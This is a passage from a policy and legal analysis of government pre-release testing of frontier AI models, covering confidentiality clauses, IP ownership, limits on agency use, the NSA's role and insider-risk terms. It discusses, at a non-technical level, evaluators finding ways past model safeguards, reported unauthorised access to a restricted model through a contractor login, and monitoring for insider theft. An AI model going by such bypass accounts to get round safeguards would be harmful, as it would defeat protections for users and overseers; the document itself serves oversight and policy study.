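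The order's wording on test results is broader still. The text published by the White House provides for agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", not only with the company that built the model. Unless the framework has a narrower term, an agency could argue that it may show one company's results to a competitor. In September 2026, about five weeks after the White House said it had completed the framework, sources told Axios that it was still unclear who had access to the models or reviewed them.

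Contractors' staff may also work for other clients. An agency can have them sign a confidentiality agreement only with the agency, or it can have them sign one with the developer, which gives the developer a direct claim against them. For US national laboratories run by contractors, the CRADA statute adds a guiding principle that classified and legally protected sensitive information "shall be appropriately safeguarded", but it doesn't specify how.

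One group in NIST's research consortium will work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on weaknesses in language models for intelligence analysis. Research related to national security would take place in separate groups under additional security requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice. NIST planned to determine the requirements for this work after the consortium's launch, so an organisation could join before knowing them.

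Another approach is to reduce what the recipients see. According to NIST's *Announcement*, CAISI's CRADA with OpenMined covers research on testing AI systems while the models, data or test questions stay confidential. With such methods, fewer people might need to see a developer's secrets. The parties would still need rules for the results, because someone has to read them.

#### Britain's AI Security Institute

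The clearest record of sharing between the two governments involves test results rather than models. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and gave the results to its US counterpart under a memorandum between the two institutes. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* bases this account on Anthropic's announcement of the model, which suggests that the company did not object to the sharing. The US institute did not announce an agreement with Anthropic until August. A government may therefore receive the results of tests on a developer's model even if the two have announced no testing agreement.

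By 2025 the AI Security Institute and CAISI were both testing safeguards for Anthropic and OpenAI. When a developer supplies both evaluators directly, neither needs to pass the developer's documents to the other, and the developer can give one more material than the other. The AI Security Institute praised its collaboration with CAISI but did not say whether it could send CAISI its own findings without asking the developer.

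In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

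A confidentiality clause normally restricts the recipient and leaves the owner free to show its property to anyone, but the administration's request restricted the owner. It was only a request, but a developer could accept the same limit in a testing agreement by promising not to show the model to other evaluators during the government's review. The developer would then need that government's permission before letting another government test the model.

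Information that reaches AISI could also reach other governments. Britain and Australia have agreed to share information on emerging AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which gives no rules for information that belongs to a company. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada announced in October 2026 that they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. During an exchange, visiting scientists may learn as much informally as they would from a formal report.

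A developer can guard against this with a term that forbids AISI to share the developer's information with another government without written consent. Intelligence services commonly have a similar rule for sharing with each other. The CRADA statute would provide little protection at that point, because it regulates US federal agencies and their laboratories.

#### Trusted partners

Trusted partners receive the model before its wider release. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the order does not define "trusted partners", and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the list of partners was unknown to the public and much of the industry. Whether partners may also see the government's test findings is a separate question. A bank that is about to connect a model to its own systems has good reason to ask about known flaws. But telling more organisations about them makes a leak more likely,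 and the government may have promised the developer not to disclose them.

### How long the duty lasts

Contracts often protect ordinary confidential information for a fixed period, commonly two to five years, and trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. A single short period for everything would be risky for a developer, because its trade secrets could lose legal protection when the duty of confidentiality ends. The period can start when the owner hands over the information or when the agreement ends. If testing lasts several years, starting the period at the end of the agreement protects the oldest documents for much longer.

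Some secrets lose their value sooner than others. A launch date is useless to a rival after the launch, while the rules for selecting training data may stay valuable through several generations of models. A well-drafted clause can end the duty of confidentiality for particular items at a particular event, such as the model's public release.

Most clauses also require the recipient to return or destroy its copies when the work ends or the owner asks, and to confirm in writing that it has done so. They usually let the recipient keep automatic backups, and sometimes one archive copy. When an evaluator has used the developer's servers, closing the account ends its access, but the evaluator still has its notes, saved answers and successful attacks. The developer's servers may also have recorded the evaluator's secret questions, so the duty to return or destroy copies has to bind both sides.

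A government evaluator can't freely promise to destroy everything a developer gives it. US law lets federal agencies destroy their records only under approved schedules, and a developer's document that an agency has used in official work may well be a federal record. A realistic clause would let the agency keep a restricted copy for as long as the law requires, and would keep the duty of confidentiality in force for at least as long as the agency holds that copy.

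### Review before publication

Research contracts usually give each party time, often 30 to 60 days, to read the other's draft and remove its own confidential information. A developer could use this right to strike out the design of a filter, but not the conclusion that the filter failed. If it also had the right to approve the text, it could suppress both.

Under the NIST consortium's amended CRADA, members may describe the consortium only in NIST's fixed wording, and NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members that go further. Members may reshare announcements on social media if NIST was the original source. NIST asks members to send it drafts of outside articles, such as opinion pieces, for review and clearance.

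The fixed wording says that NIST does not endorse any product, so the restriction may be mainly meant to keep NIST's name out of advertisements. It is also broad enough to cover criticism of the consortium. A similar term in a testing agreement would let the government decide what a developer could reveal about the government's own conduct during the test.

### An example: a way past the safeguards

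Suppose a CAISI evaluator finds a way past an unreleased model's safeguards, using the developer's confidential description of them and CAISI's own testing method. Under a common type of clause in the agreement, CAISI may share confidential information, including its findings, only with staff and contractors who need it for the test. Sharing it with anyone else requires the developer's written consent.

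The finding combines two kinds of information. The description came from the developer, so if the agreement is a CRADA, subparagraph (A) forbids its disclosure, with no time limit. The flaw is a research result, so the laboratory's director may protect it for up to five years under subparagraph (B) if it would count as confidential business information. If a report quotes the description to explain the flaw, CAISI would have to apply the stricter rule to the whole report or put the developer's material in a separate annex.

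CAISI can tell the developer about a vulnerability immediately, because this doesn't break any promise to the developer. The evaluator will probably do this in a call. If the clause covers only information labeled confidential, someone must then confirm in writing that the call was confidential. The period before a fix can be short, as it was for the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities.

The table applies the assumed clause to each possible recipient. A real agreement could give different answers.

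| Recipient | May CAISI tell them? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues and contractors on the test | Yes, if they need to know and have accepted the same duties | Immediately |
| The developer | Yes, except for classified details that its staff are not cleared to see | Immediately |
| The NSA or another US agency | Only with consent, unless its staff have joined the test or the agreement covers the whole government | Once the developer consents |
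| AISI | Only with consent, though the developer can tell AISI itself | Once the developer consents |
| Trusted partners | Only with consent, though the developer can warn them itself | Preferably before they start using the model |
| Rival developers | Only with consent, unless CAISI independently finds the flaw in the rival's model | Once CAISI has confirmed it there |
| The public | The conclusion, without the developer's confidential details | After the fix and the developer's review |

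Another possible recipient is the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form with the NSA, CISA and others. In it, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure help to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. A fault in the ordinary software around a model would count as a software vulnerability, but a weakness in the model's learned refusals might not. A report to the clearinghouse could reach the developer's competitors, so the agreement needs to specify whether CAISI may send one.

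The hardest choice is whether to warn rival developers, whose models may have the same flaw and some of which may already be in public use. A warning could prevent harm, but it could also show a competitor how the first developer's safeguards work. CAISI could try its own method on the rival's model without using the first developer's description, and report what it found without naming the first developer. If the method works only with that description, CAISI needs the first developer's consent, and a refusal would leave the rival's users exposed. The parties could agree in advance to allow a general warning after a fixed period. Security researchers often wait 90 days before publishing flaws in ordinary software.

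If an outside researcher publishes the same flaw on the Wednesday, CAISI may discuss what the researcher has published, but it still cannot use the developer's documents to explain why the flaw exists. If a court demands CAISI's report, CAISI would notify the developer and hand over only what the order requires.

The duty of confidentiality continues after the developer fixes the flaw, even though the fix makes the flaw less dangerous. CAISI can send the developer a draft for publication or use the finding in more general advice. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a similar plan in Britain to draw on three years of testing and research to help establish best practice, which could later inform formal standards. Advice to check for a broad class of weakness need not reveal which model had it, as long as the institute has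 tested enough models to hide the source.

When the test ends, the developer closes CAISI's account, and CAISI returns the developer's description or keeps a restricted copy if records law requires one. If the laboratory's director granted the longest ordinary protection, that protection expires five years after that Monday. The ban on disclosing the description lasts as long as the description remains confidential.

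## Who owns the model, the tests and the findings, and what may the government do with them?

When an evaluator finds a way past a model's safeguards, the confidentiality terms determine whom it may tell. Intellectual property terms and use restrictions determine who owns the report and the fix, and whether another agency may use the attack. Use restrictions matter most for things nobody can own, such as the fact that a model has a weakness, because an agency can still promise not to exploit that weakness.

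### Background IP and the products of a test

Research contracts usually leave each party's background IP with that party and license the other to use it only for the project. The parties then divide up whatever the project creates. Listing the background IP before work starts helps, but a model test makes it harder to separate from new IP because the developer may change its safeguards during the test, sometimes on the tester's advice. One file can then contain both a filter the developer brought and a correction the tester suggested.

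None of the published memoranda with developers allocates ownership. The table's answers are therefore based on general US law and the CRADA statute, and a signed agreement could change most of them.

| Item | Likely owner | Legal basis | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Background IP, protected mainly as a trade secret | The evaluator retrains a copy, and both sides claim the altered version |
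| Evaluator's test questions | Evaluator, or the contractor that wrote them | Secrecy and contract; copyright only for a contractor's work | The developer's servers record the questions and the developer trains on them |
| Model outputs | Possibly nobody | Contract, since US copyright requires a human author | The evaluator wants to keep the answers after the test |
| Evaluation software | Whoever wrote it, except that federal employees' code has no US copyright | Copyright and contract | The evaluator's tool includes code that the developer supplied |
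| Vulnerability reports | Evaluator controls the document; nobody owns the facts | Confidentiality terms and, in a CRADA, section 3710a(c)(7) | The developer objects when the evaluator tries the same attack on a rival |
| New safeguard methods | Developer, if its staff devised them alone | Trade secret or patent law | The idea came from an evaluator's remark in a call |
| Patentable inventions | Usually the inventor's employer | Patent law and, in a CRADA, section 3710a(b) | The parties disagree about whether the invention predates the agreement |

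US copyright law doesn't cover work that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so CAISI can't rely on copyright to stop a developer from copying its test questions in the United States. It has to keep the questions secret or get the developer to promise not to copy them. A contractor can hold copyright in questions that its own staff write, and CAISI then needs the contractor's permission to reuse them. In Britain, the Crown owns the copyright in civil servants' work, so AISI can rely on copyright to protect the questions its staff write.

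Copyright gives developers little protection for model outputs, so they rely on contracts. Their commercial terms commonly forbid customers to train competing models on those outputs. An evaluation agreement needs its own rule on training with outputs because a tester with a helpful-only version of the model can collect answers that no customer could obtain.

### Inventions under a CRADA

If a testing agreement is a CRADA, subsection (b) of *Cooperative research and development agreements*, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, governs inventions that are or may be patentable, such as a new technique for spotting disguised requests. A model's weights, its test scores and a list of its weaknesses generally don't qualify, so the subsection gives the government no rights in them.

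When a developer's employee alone makes an invention, the developer may keep title "in exchange for normally granting" the government a licence. When a laboratory employee makes all or part of an invention, the laboratory must ensure that the developer has the option of an exclusive licence for a field of use the parties negotiated beforehand. The laboratory may also transfer its patent rights to the developer outright, and may ask for reasonable compensation.

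Suppose a CAISI scientist and a developer's engineer together devise a filter that recognises a weapons question split across several conversations. The developer takes an exclusive licence for safeguards on general-purpose language models. It could then sue rivals that used the filter, because the statute gives an exclusive licensee the right to enforce the patent. A safeguard that a government scientist helped invent would protect only that company's customers.

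The government can make the developer license the invention to someone else, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that the developer isn't reasonably meeting. The developer can appeal and go to court. CAISI would do better to negotiate a narrow field at the start. It could also decline to seek a patent, since patent applications normally become public after 18 months and this one would show attackers how the filter works.

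#### The government's own-use licence

The government receives a nonexclusive, nontransferable, irrevocable, paid-up licence to use the invention, or have others use it on the government's behalf, anywhere in the world. "Paid-up" means that the government owes no further fee, and "irrevocable" means that the licence cannot be withdrawn, even if the parties fall out. The licence is not limited to the laboratory that did the research, so the NSA or an NSA contractor could use a filter that came out of a CAISI test.

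Even without a licence, the government can use a patented invention, but it must compensate the owner. The CRADA licence removes that cost. It doesn't entitle the government to the developer's code or weights, so an agency that wants the filter may have to build its own version.

The statute bars the government from "publicly" disclosing trade secrets when it uses its licence to an invention that a laboratory employee helped to make, which leaves room for agencies to share those secrets with each other. The statute's general ban on disclosing a partner's secrets omits that word, so a developer could argue that the stricter general ban still protects whatever the developer supplied.

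It is unclear how firmly the government must insist on a licence to a developer's own inventions. The word "normally" suggests that the parties may agree otherwise. Yet Congress once gave the National Nuclear Security Administration a power, which expired in October 2005, to waive these licences where they would hinder the commercialisation of an important invention. That power would have been largely unnecessary if every laboratory could already drop the licence by agreement.

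#### The date and scope of an invention

The same chapter of the U.S. Code treats an invention as "made" either when someone conceives it or when someone first actually puts it into practice. If an engineer sketches a safeguard in January, signs a testing agreement in February and first gets the safeguard working in March, during the test, the government could claim a licence to an idea that the developer regards as background IP. A dated list of unfinished ideas, attached to the agreement, would help the developer contest the claim.

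The rules apply to inventions made under the agreement, so the description of the joint work also matters. NIST's 2018 template puts that description in a research plan attached as an appendix. If the plan covered only measuring a model's hacking ability, the developer could more easily argue that a new training method fell outside it.

In a consortium, the laboratory must offer the members licence rights that together equal what one exclusive licensee would have held, so a single developer can't count on exclusivity. The statute leaves the division of those rights to the members' contracts. Even if the contracts of NIST's AI consortium divided them in detail, they would be only a rough guide to the terms of a bilateral test.

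Contractors that build tools for the evaluator come under a different statute, the Bayh-Dole Act. According to the text on GovInfo, a contractor that elects to keep rights in an invention must file for a patent on time, and the agency gets a paid-up licence much like the one in a CRADA. A company that tests a developer's model with public money could therefore own the patent on the testing method.

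### A British ownership clause

Britain has published one relevant ownership clause, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 *Memorandum of Understanding* with the technology department that houses AISI. The memorandum covers the independent research institute's advice to the department's AI regulation team, not model testing.

Under clause 8.1, the institute keeps its existing rights in the information it provides. It also owns any new rights that arise from its work with the team. In return it grants the team a worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free licence "for any purpose directly connected with the project".

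The British licence covers every kind of intellectual property, including copyright in a report, but lets the department use it only for work "directly connected" with the project. The US licence covers only patentable inventions but allows government use well beyond the project. A developer worried about intelligence agencies would prefer the British wording, at least if the project were narrowly defined. The published copy leaves the project's subject blank, so an outsider can't tell which uses the British wording would allow.

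The clause would suit AISI badly as it stands, because it gives new rights to the outside organisation, whereas in a model test the government's staff may write most of the questions and software. The memorandum is also not intended to be legally binding. The department could probably rely on it as permission, but the institute might struggle to hold the department to the permitted purposes.

### Evaluation and operational use

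Ownership doesn't settle what an agency may do with a model it has on loan. Suppose the NSA receives an unreleased model to measure its hacking ability, runs it against office router software, and the model finds a real flaw. The developer still owns the model and nobody owns the flaw, but the agency now knows how to break into thousands of offices. Scoring the model's hacking ability is evaluation. Using the flaw to break into a foreign ministry would be an operational use, and so would routinely scanning a government network with the model to defend it.

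A use restriction can limit access to a stated purpose, list the systems on which testers may run the model, or require the agency to report every flaw to the maker of the affected software. It can also leave operational use to a separate contract with its own price and conditions. A purpose clause alone is weak, because in the router example the agency found the flaw while evaluating the model.

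No public text sets limits on what the government may do with a model it can access before release. Executive Order 14409 doesn't define "use", and the framework that might define it is unpublished. The nearest thing to a purpose clause for CAISI's agreements is a sentence in NIST's May 2026 announcement, which describes "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research" to assess capabilities and advance AI security. "Targeted research" could cover a great deal. CAISI's page on the NIST website describes an even wider remit, which includes "harnessing" the potential of commercial systems as well as securing them.

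#### Finding flaws in computer systems

Section 2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, comes closest to addressing the government's own systems. It directs officials to help agencies obtain covered frontier models for cyber defence, where appropriate, and sets up the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The order doesn't settle whether an agency may also use a model it received for testing to serve those goals. An agency could argue that it may, while a developer could reply that pre-release access comes under section 3 and is therefore subject to limits on use.

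A reported NSA test shows why a complete ban on defensive use of test findings would be hard to justify. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reports that, according to Senator Mark Warner, the agency's director said Anthropic's Mythos 5 got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within several hours in controlled testing. Such a test measures the model but also shows the agency where its defences fail, and it would be absurd for a contract to forbid the NSA to fix those weaknesses.

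No public text permits or forbids testing a model on other people's systems. The NSA's reported trial of Mythos on foreign networks is described as an evaluation, but it also produces a list of ways into those networks. Defense One, citing the New York Times, adds that the agency was also using the model to test the defences of US military networks.

That work seems to have rested on arrangements other than a testing agreement. The same article mentions "carveouts" that the NSA had obtained from Anthropic. In June, Defense One (2026) relayed an Economist post in which an official said that the agency's red teams, who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos. The official said this was because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected security researchers and organisations. Who could use the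 model therefore depended on how the agency had obtained it, and an agency that obtains the same model in several ways needs to track which terms apply.

#### Training another model

An agency could train its own model on the answers it collected from a developer's model during a test, a technique called distillation. It could also use them to train a filter that recognises dangerous output. A developer might welcome the filter but strongly object to a rival model built by the government.

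Neither the order nor the published memoranda mention training. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days after the order, lets national security agencies customise commercial AI, or develop their own where commercial products don't suit. It also directs them to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks", but it contains no rule on distillation by the agencies themselves.

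The memorandum also directs intelligence and defence leaders to set up shared exchanges of data and models for common missions. It doesn't specify whether these exchanges may include models lent for testing. A developer that wanted to prevent this would need an express term, because a model in a shared exchange could reach users who had never seen the testing agreement.

#### Choosing what to buy

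Test results would help an agency decide which company's model to buy. CAISI already supports purchasing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes CAISI's agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, develop evaluation methods for its AI platform. The announcement doesn't mention findings from unreleased models.

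Using CAISI's test results in purchasing decisions would raise two difficulties. The version that CAISI tests may lack the safeguards and final adjustments of the product on sale, so its results could mislead a buyer. The government would also have a record, good or bad, of companies that had volunteered for testing, but none of their competitors. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind partly addresses this with a clause that keeps participation from affecting later competitions, but it is less clear that the clause would stop a buyer from reading the results. No equivalent US text is public.

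#### Restricting a release

No public text prevents the government from using test findings against the developer. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing of models, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the disclaimer doesn't cover export controls, and that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Defence Industry Europe presents the controls as a response to the NSA's tests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says they were "apparently" prompted by a report from Amazon of a way around the safeguards, and that they were not based on any formal testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* gives two reported causes, unauthorised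 access to restricted models and the bypassing of guardrails in public ones. Only Defence Industry Europe attributes the controls to a government evaluation, so the case is poor evidence that evaluators' findings led to enforcement.

The sequence is clearer with OpenAI. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's statement that it had previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to officials before the model's limited launch at the government's request. The statement doesn't establish that the preview caused the request, but a developer deciding how much to show officials would notice the order of events.

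An agreement could realistically require officials to show the developer a finding and hear its reply before acting on it, except in an emergency or where the evidence is classified. A developer could also ask for a promise that test results will never support a restriction, but the government could hardly agree to ignore evidence that a model was dangerous.

### The NSA's role

A civilian laboratory has little reason to keep a software flaw secret for long, but the NSA may, because unrepaired flaws can help it gather intelligence. The government decides whether to disclose or keep such flaws through an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the NSA takes part. The agency could therefore use a developer's model to add to its stock of undisclosed flaws during what the developer understood to be a safety test.

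Limits on use are also harder to check at an intelligence agency. A developer may see signs of unusual activity when the model runs on its own servers, but on a classified network it learns only what the agency chooses to tell it. Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said that people would check the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law, which Defense One explains as surveillance law and internal rules. Those checks protect people whose communications the agency might collect, and wouldn't necessarily catch a breach of a company's contract.

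The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the choice of an intelligence agency to lead the assessments significant, and warns that foreign developers may face objections at home if they submit models to such an agency. It advises developers to study the protection terms before they opt in. Still, there is a good reason to choose the NSA, because few civilian offices could match its ability to judge whether a model is a serious hacking tool.

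The government's case for wider use is partly about time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House believed that American companies and agencies could use advanced models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. By that reasoning, a strict evaluation-only rule would waste up to 30 days in which the model could be used to protect hospitals and military networks. The argument is strong for repairing flaws that a test reveals, but weaker for attacking foreign systems, because such attacks don't repair American ones.

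Officials also don't want a supplier to be able to switch off a system during a mission. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system that personnel depend on. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 over the summer, but this gives the argument only limited support because it happened during a dispute over the government's own export controls.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax restrictions on certain military uses, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see this directive as a response to the Anthropic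 dispute.

It is uncertain whether an evaluation-only clause would count as such conduct. A developer could argue that nobody depends on an unreleased model for a mission. An agency could cite another passage of the memorandum, which calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The memorandum lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year, for example for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore end a company's other contracts and still test its models, but the company would be negotiating limits on their use with an agency that could let the waiver lapse.

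## How do agreements guard against insiders who leak or steal?

Even if a government agrees to strict terms on confidentiality and use, one employee with access can still leak or steal a developer's secrets. Insider-risk terms are meant to prevent this by limiting who gets access, recording what they do with it and restricting how much one person can take. No published agreement with a developer contains such terms, so the best public guides are the rules that governments apply to their own staff and networks, and past cases in which insiders got around similar rules.

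### Who the insiders are

A malicious insider deliberately takes or passes on information, perhaps for money, revenge or a job with a competitor. A coerced insider does so under pressure, for example after a foreign intelligence service threatens their relatives. A careless insider means no harm but sends a file to the wrong address, shares a login or pastes secret test questions into a public chatbot.

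Training and automatic blocks on outgoing email prevent many careless mistakes, but a thief can plan around them. Background checks may turn up debts or lies that suggest someone will steal, but coercion can begin years after the check. Coerced employees are more likely to report a threat if they won't lose their jobs for doing so.

All three kinds of insider can be found among agency staff, contractors, the staff of trusted partners and the developer's own employees. Agency staff hold the test questions and the logins to the model, and the agency can vet, monitor and discipline them directly. Contractors may have the same access but work for another employer. The staff of trusted partners work for neither the government nor the developer.

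The developer's employees usually have the most access, including to the model's weights. They could also leak or steal the evaluator's secret test questions, which may pass through the developer's servers. Insider-risk terms therefore need to bind both the developer and the evaluator.

### Past cases

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools and documents, which it called Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had copied the material from an agency network the year before. A federal jury convicted him in July 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images. An internal CIA review found that the agency did not monitor users' activity on the network and learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it. Schulte had a security clearance, so vetting alone did not prevent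 the leak.

Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, the cyber division of the defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole at least eight components of hacking tools that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to a Russian broker. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reports that Williams admitted causing the company an estimated $35 million in losses. The case is a reason to limit access for senior managers as well as junior staff.

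Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. Prosecutors said he began three years after joining Google in 2019, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts because there wasn't enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

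On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Reports put the restitution he must also pay at about $190,000 but differ on the fine, which is $2,500 in Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 in Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

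The reported case closest to a model test involves Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected users. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a private online group gained access to the model in April 2026. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Its members reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared.

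Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* adds, also citing Bloomberg, that the group had not broken into Anthropic's own infrastructure. If the reports are right, the contractor's login worked for a model the contractor had no permission to use, and the main obstacle was finding the model's address. Checking each user's permission for each model would probably have kept the group out.

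None of these four cases involved a government evaluator testing a developer's model. That is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, because the first US agreements date from 2024, an evaluator would probably report a leak to the developer in confidence, and the CIA didn't notice its own loss for about a year.

### What the terms can require

Suppose a developer lends a helpful-only model to a team of 12 government testers for 20 working days. An insider-risk term could set conditions that apply before the test, during it and in the months after.

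#### Before the test

The first safeguard is vetting, in which an employer or government office checks each tester's identity, criminal record and perhaps finances and foreign contacts. The agreement has to specify the level of vetting and whether the developer can reject a tester. A developer may have good reason to reject someone who recently worked for a rival, but if it could reject anyone, it could also exclude the people most likely to find problems.

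The two sides can agree on a list of named users, as NIST does for members of its AI consortium. Each tester gets a separate login, because a shared password makes it impossible to tell who did what. Control PL-4 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for government computer systems, requires that before users get access, they confirm that they have read the rules of behaviour and will follow them. NIST describes these rules as one type of access agreement, alongside nondisclosure and conflict-of-interest agreements.

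Conflict-of-interest rules require testers to disclose outside clients, shares in AI companies and job negotiations. Job negotiations matter because people often take information when they are about to change jobs. Ding's thefts reportedly began while another company was trying to recruit him. A tester who reports a job offer from a rival could move to other work until the offer lapses.

#### During the test

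Under the principle of least access, each person can open only what their task requires. A biologist on the team might use the model but never see the developer's launch plans or its list of weaknesses in cyber safeguards. A limit on outgoing data also helps protect the model's weights, because the files are so large. If the weights take up one terabyte and the system lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 100 days, five times as long as a 20-day test. The limit wouldn't protect a list of weaknesses, which a tester could photograph or memorise.

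Logs are useful only if someone reads them and the people they cover can't alter them, so someone else must control the log of a system administrator's activity. Detailed logs can also create a new leak, because a developer that receives the full text of every query receives the evaluator's secret questions. The parties could instead share only the times, locations and data volume of each login, and leave the text with the evaluator unless there is an investigation.

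Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to consent before anyone can carry out a sensitive action, such as exporting weights. It works against all three kinds of insider because the second person may notice a theft, a sign of pressure or a mistake. It fails if the two people collude or if the second approves everything without looking. It would also slow down ordinary testing, so it makes most sense for rare, irreversible actions.

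#### After the test, or after a leak

Accounts should close promptly when people no longer need them. In a draft of its catalogue, NIST calls for agencies to notify the staff who manage accounts when a user leaves, transfers or no longer needs to know the information. The draft lets each organisation set the deadline for this notice. An evaluation agreement could require it within one working day, or within the same hour for someone the agency has dismissed.

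Post-employment rules can bar a tester from working on a competing product for a period after leaving. Such rules are hard to write for AI testers because few people have the skills, and many of them move between government and industry. A long ban would discourage them from taking the job, and some places, including California, largely refuse to enforce agreements not to compete. A continuing duty of confidentiality, with an exit interview that lists what the tester saw, is easier to defend than a ban, but compliance is harder to check.

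An incident-notice clause requires one side to tell the other about a leak within a stated time. The clause needs to define an incident, because an agency that had to report only proven thefts could investigate for months before telling the developer. A developer that hears of a stolen password within hours can close the account, but a day's delay would let the thief use an unprotected model for that day. An agency may want to delay notice to avoid alerting a suspect, or because the details are classified. One compromise is to tell the developer at once which account to close and explain why later.

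### False alarms

Monitoring software alerts an investigator to unusual behaviour, such as large downloads at midnight. Even a monitor that seems accurate can flag mostly honest people. Suppose, as an illustration, that 200 people have access to an unreleased model and one of them is a thief. A monitor that catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag about four honest people on average, and at most one thief.

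| Group | People | Flagged, on average | Not flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Honest users | 199 | 3.98 | 195.02 |

The monitor produces about 0.9 true alarms and 4 false ones, so about 18% of its alarms are right (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3.98)). The share is this low because honest users outnumber the thief 199 to one. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the group contained a thief, about 2% of alarms would be right.

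Giving fewer people access helps, though it doesn't make each alarm more reliable. Suppose the agency keeps only 20 of the original 200 users, chosen at random. The chance that the thief still has access falls to one in ten, and the expected number of false alarms falls from about 4 to 0.4. The share of alarms that are right stays at 18%.

A second check makes the result more reliable. Suppose an investigator compares each flagged person's downloads with their assigned work, and this check also catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 2% of honest users. If the two checks make mistakes independently, about 91% of the people who fail both are thieves. However, requiring a person to fail both checks misses 19% of thieves instead of 10%. The mistakes may also not be independent, since both checks could wrongly flag an honest tester who works late on an urgent extra task.

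Model testers might well set off false alarms more often than other staff, because their job is to ask for weapons instructions and try to defeat safeguards. A monitor that looked for dangerous questions would flag the whole team. OpenAI dealt with part of this problem when it exempted AISI's testers from the system that bans abusive accounts. This exemption makes a tester's login more attractive to a thief, so these accounts need their own monitoring rules, based on things like login location and the volume of data copied.

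### The US rules

*Executive Order 13587*, issued by President Obama in 2011, is the main public baseline for insider risk in the US government. It requires agencies that operate or access classified computer networks to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. They must also assess their own compliance and report the results every year. The order covers everyone who uses classified networks that the government controls, including contractors.

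An interagency task force had to write minimum standards that bind the executive branch. The White House issued them in November 2012, according to *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, a notice from the DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees security at defence contractors. The notice prepared companies for similar duties, which took effect in 2016 for contractors with access to classified information.

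NIST's catalogue turns the policy into a control called PM-12, which calls for an insider-threat programme and a team from several disciplines to handle incidents. NIST's discussion of the control describes monitoring of individual employees on classified government computers, awareness training and a senior official in charge. It also recommends using personnel records, because long-running disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. NIST warns that this raises privacy concerns and advises agencies to involve lawyers. For intelligence and defence systems, *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, matches the insider-threat rules to individual controls in an earlier edition of the catalogue.

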